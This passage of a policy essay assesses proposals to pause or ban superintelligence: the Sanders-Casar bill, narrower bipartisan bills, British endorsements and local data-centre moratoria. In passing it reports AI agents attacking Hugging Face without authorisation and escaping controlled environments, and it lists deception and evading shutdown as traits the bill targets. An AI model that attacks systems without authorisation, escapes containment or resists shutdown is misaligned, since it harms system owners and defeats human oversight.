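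However, the restriction on "superintelligence precursor characteristics" restores some of the lost scope. Roll Call lists these characteristics as the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, or modify the system's own functions. HK01 adds unauthorised cyberattacks and the ability to evade shutdown commands. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without authorisation in July, so this part of the bill could plausibly apply to existing systems and might stop a good deal of work immediately.

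How much the restriction would stop depends on what happens to a system with one of these traits. According to HK01, nobody could develop, deploy, own or fund one. Stan describes a system's ability to change its own functions as a warning sign for officials to watch for, and the sponsors' release says the department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. The restriction would work like a safety standard if a company could remove the trait and carry on, but otherwise it would be closer to a ban on some current products.

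Donald Trump has added to the confusion about the word "superintelligence." The day before the bill appeared, he told the United Nations that American government documents would call AI "super intelligence" from then on, because "artificial" made it sound fake. Common Dreams wrote that he seemed unaware the word already had a specific meaning. If his usage spreads, voters who hear about a ban on superintelligence may think it covers all AI.

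### Who backs the bill

The Los Angeles Times names two AI company employees who endorsed the bill even though it would interrupt their employers' work. They are Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind. Scholz, speaking for himself, thought the most likely result of the current path was an "existential catastrophe for humanity". Two endorsements are little evidence of what their colleagues think.

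The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, shares the worry behind the ban but did not endorse it. Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, told Roll Call that Sanders and Casar deserved credit but that a "more measured approach" was necessary. Three weeks earlier he had called for an enforceable deal between Trump and Xi Jinping, so he was willing to support some ambitious measures.

The bill's known sponsors in Congress all caucus with the Democrats. Steve Bannon, who signed FLI's call to prohibit superintelligence, attended a conference on AI legislation in September where Sanders spoke. Both men also oppose new data centres. But Bannon has no vote in Congress, and his agreement with Sanders about the danger has not brought the bill visible support from Republican members.

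The usual objection to a pause is that China would keep developing AI. Representative Brett Guthrie, a Kentucky Republican, made it at a conference in September, and Casar told reporters that some people in the technology industry had also objected to a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. In MeriTalk's *Rep. Casar*, he answers that Chinese developers train their models on American ones, so a US pause would slow China as well. That may be true of companies that copy American systems, but Chinese researchers could still advance on their own. Casar seems to accept this, since he also wants a verifiable treaty with China, and the bill would direct the government to seek one.

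On 3 November the Democrats won both the House and the Senate. The next day Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona, one of the bill's original sponsors, said the party should put the pause, regulation and the ban at the top of its agenda "on day 1". Landes rightly treats these as three separate requests in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban as Democrats Prepare to Take Control*. Sanders and Casar had said before the election that a Democratic Congress should make the bill a priority, but Ansari has no committee leadership post from which to advance it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep*.

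The bills will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Trump could veto whatever passed, and overriding him would take two-thirds of both chambers. He told the United Nations, "We will only encourage superintelligence". The election has made hearings and perhaps a vote more likely, but it has raised the bill's chance of becoming law much less.

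Supporters will also have to answer people who hope to benefit from AI. One man replied to Ansari's post that he had terminal lung cancer and asked her to reconsider because AI research might save his life. This argument could be persuasive. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, based on a survey of 1,330 Americans in February and March, found that only 17% expected AI to be good for the country over the next decade, but 57% expected it to help medical research. Casar seems aware of the problem. He told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI and that he was excited about medical breakthroughs.

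### Narrower bills in Congress and the states

Some narrower proposals have sponsors from both parties. The Democrat Josh Gottheimer and the Republican Mike Lawler introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act on 3 September, the day Sanders and Casar announced their bill. It would have a federal standards agency publish guidelines on how organisations can safely deploy AI agents, but Common Dreams reports that the guidelines would be voluntary. Companies could ignore them, so the bill gained its Republican sponsor with a very weak demand.

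The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, from Republican senator Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would require more. Developers would have to give the Department of Energy information about their systems before deploying them, and the department would analyse it and help draft recommendations for Congress. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) calls the bill "an exciting step" towards preventing catastrophe. That was one staff author's view, but MIRI has drafted a far stricter international agreement, so at least some people who want a halt are evidently willing to support disclosure as a step towards one.

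Also in September 2026, ten House members from both parties urged their leaders to speed up pending AI oversight bills, according to ExecutiveGov. They cited cases in which AI agents had escaped controlled environments. Their request added no new restriction, which probably made it easier for members of both parties to sign, but ten members are only about 2% of the House.

Backing from both parties has not been enough to get binding rules through Congress. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, have proposed a federal AI law, which Transformer covered under the headline "The best AI bill yet may not get far." In June, Trump issued an executive order that set up a process for testing frontier models, but it is voluntary for companies. When Sanders's bill appeared, the Associated Press noted that lawmakers had struggled to agree even on much less sweeping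 rules.

States have gone further. Illinois's SB 315 and California's SB 813, both signed in 2026, deal with audits and transparency. Such laws let a company keep training and selling models if it discloses what it is doing and allows outsiders to check. They therefore score low on depth, but they are law, and no American legislature has enacted a halt to frontier training.

In September 2026 Gavin Newsom, who had vetoed California's SB 1047, signed an order to speed up a state law that calls for independent oversight of AI companies. This somewhat supports the view of Nate Soares's friend that a weaker SB 1047 might have survived. But by then Newsom was a possible presidential candidate and AI had been in the news all summer, so he might have accepted a stronger bill in 2026.

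### What British parliamentarians endorse

ControlAI wants to prohibit superintelligence, but it asks British politicians to endorse a milder statement. In it, signatories warn that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security, praise specialised AI for science and medicine, and ask the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems. By December 2025, more than 100 parliamentarians from several parties had endorsed it, including members of the Commons, the Lords and the devolved legislatures.

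That is more than the 63 politicians who signed the letter organised by PauseAI's British branch. The comparison is loose, since ControlAI's main work is briefing lawmakers. A politician also has several reasons to agree with ControlAI's statement, because she can support medical AI, worry about superintelligence and commit only to regulation that the government had already promised.

The statement's endorsers call for safety standards, but they also say publicly that superintelligence would threaten national security. ControlAI can cite that position when it asks them for a prohibition, though it is unknown whether they would vote for one. Even 100 members would be fewer than a tenth of the two Houses at Westminster, and endorsing the statement does not commit them to a particular bill.

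### Halts on data centres

A town's moratorium on data centres is narrow but strict, because it stops all construction of them there without restricting what companies do with computers elsewhere. A resident could support one without having any opinion about superintelligence. In August 2025, for example, the city council of St Charles, Missouri, voted for a one-year halt after residents objected to a large project near the wells that supply their water.

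Annenberg found that 49% of Americans opposed new data centres in their area, 21% supported them and 30% were neutral. Of all respondents, 31% were strongly opposed. Only 14% expected AI to have a good effect on household utility costs. In a later poll by AP-NORC and the University of Chicago, 53% of Americans were extremely or very concerned about AI's effect on the environment, up from 41% a year earlier.

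In November 2026, voters also decided roughly 45 local ballot measures on data centres and passed about 33 restrictive ones, according to Landes, who uses second-hand figures. Tom's Hardware overstates this as a majority of Americans voting against data centres. Only some communities held a vote, and they were probably the ones where people were already opposed to data centres. The restrictive measures may include zoning rules and conditions as well as moratoria. Still, these are binding local decisions on a real activity, and the campaigns for an AI pause have nothing comparable.

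The voters' main complaints were electricity bills, noise and strain on local infrastructure. These problems are immediate, and residents can easily check them without trusting an AI researcher's forecast. The town also has to live with them, while most of the benefits go elsewhere. An official who refuses permission can please local voters without deciding whether AI is dangerous.

That also makes the opposition easier to buy off. The White House persuaded companies to sign a "ratepayer protection pledge" on power supplies and costs, and Trump ordered data centres to pay energy dividends to nearby communities. Tom's Hardware judged that most voters thought this too little, too late. But the offers addressed what residents were complaining about, and a more generous one might satisfy many of them.

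Sanders has tried to connect local opposition to data centers with the broader fear of AI. His Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act would stop construction until Congress passed a law that "safeguards the public from the dangers of artificial intelligence" (U.S. Senate, 2026). The bill's findings quote both FLI's 2023 pause letter and its 2025 statement on superintelligence, according to the summary *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026). The sponsors' immediate argument was more practical. They wanted time to write strong federal rules, as Noor reports in *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*.

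This bill is clearer than many campaigns' demands about when its limits would be lifted, because it is easy to tell whether Congress has passed a law. But weak protections could be enough to lift them, as with Irreplaceable's freeze.

### Whether local halts limit AI or move it

A single local halt mostly moves construction elsewhere. The United States has more than 3,000 counties, so even if each of the 33 successful measures had closed a whole county to data centres, about 99% of counties would still be open. Far fewer than 3,000 have enough power, land and water for a large project, so each refusal matters more than that percentage suggests. But a company that loses one site can usually look for another, perhaps in a poorer place with less capacity to resist.

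Moving a data centre still delays it. Suppose a company plans ten equally large data centres, and local opposition forces it to move two, delaying each by a year. For that year, the company has 20% less new computing power than planned. It might train smaller models, or protect its largest training runs and offer less computing power to customers. Only the first response slows frontier development, and the town can't control which one the company chooses.

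If refusals spread across whole states, suitable sites would become scarce and the delays would grow. A national moratorium would go further, since American companies could not avoid it by building in another county. They could still build abroad, which is presumably why Sanders's bill would also restrict exports of advanced chips to countries without comparable protections. Even then, companies could keep training models in the data centres they already have, and better algorithms would let them do more with the same machines.
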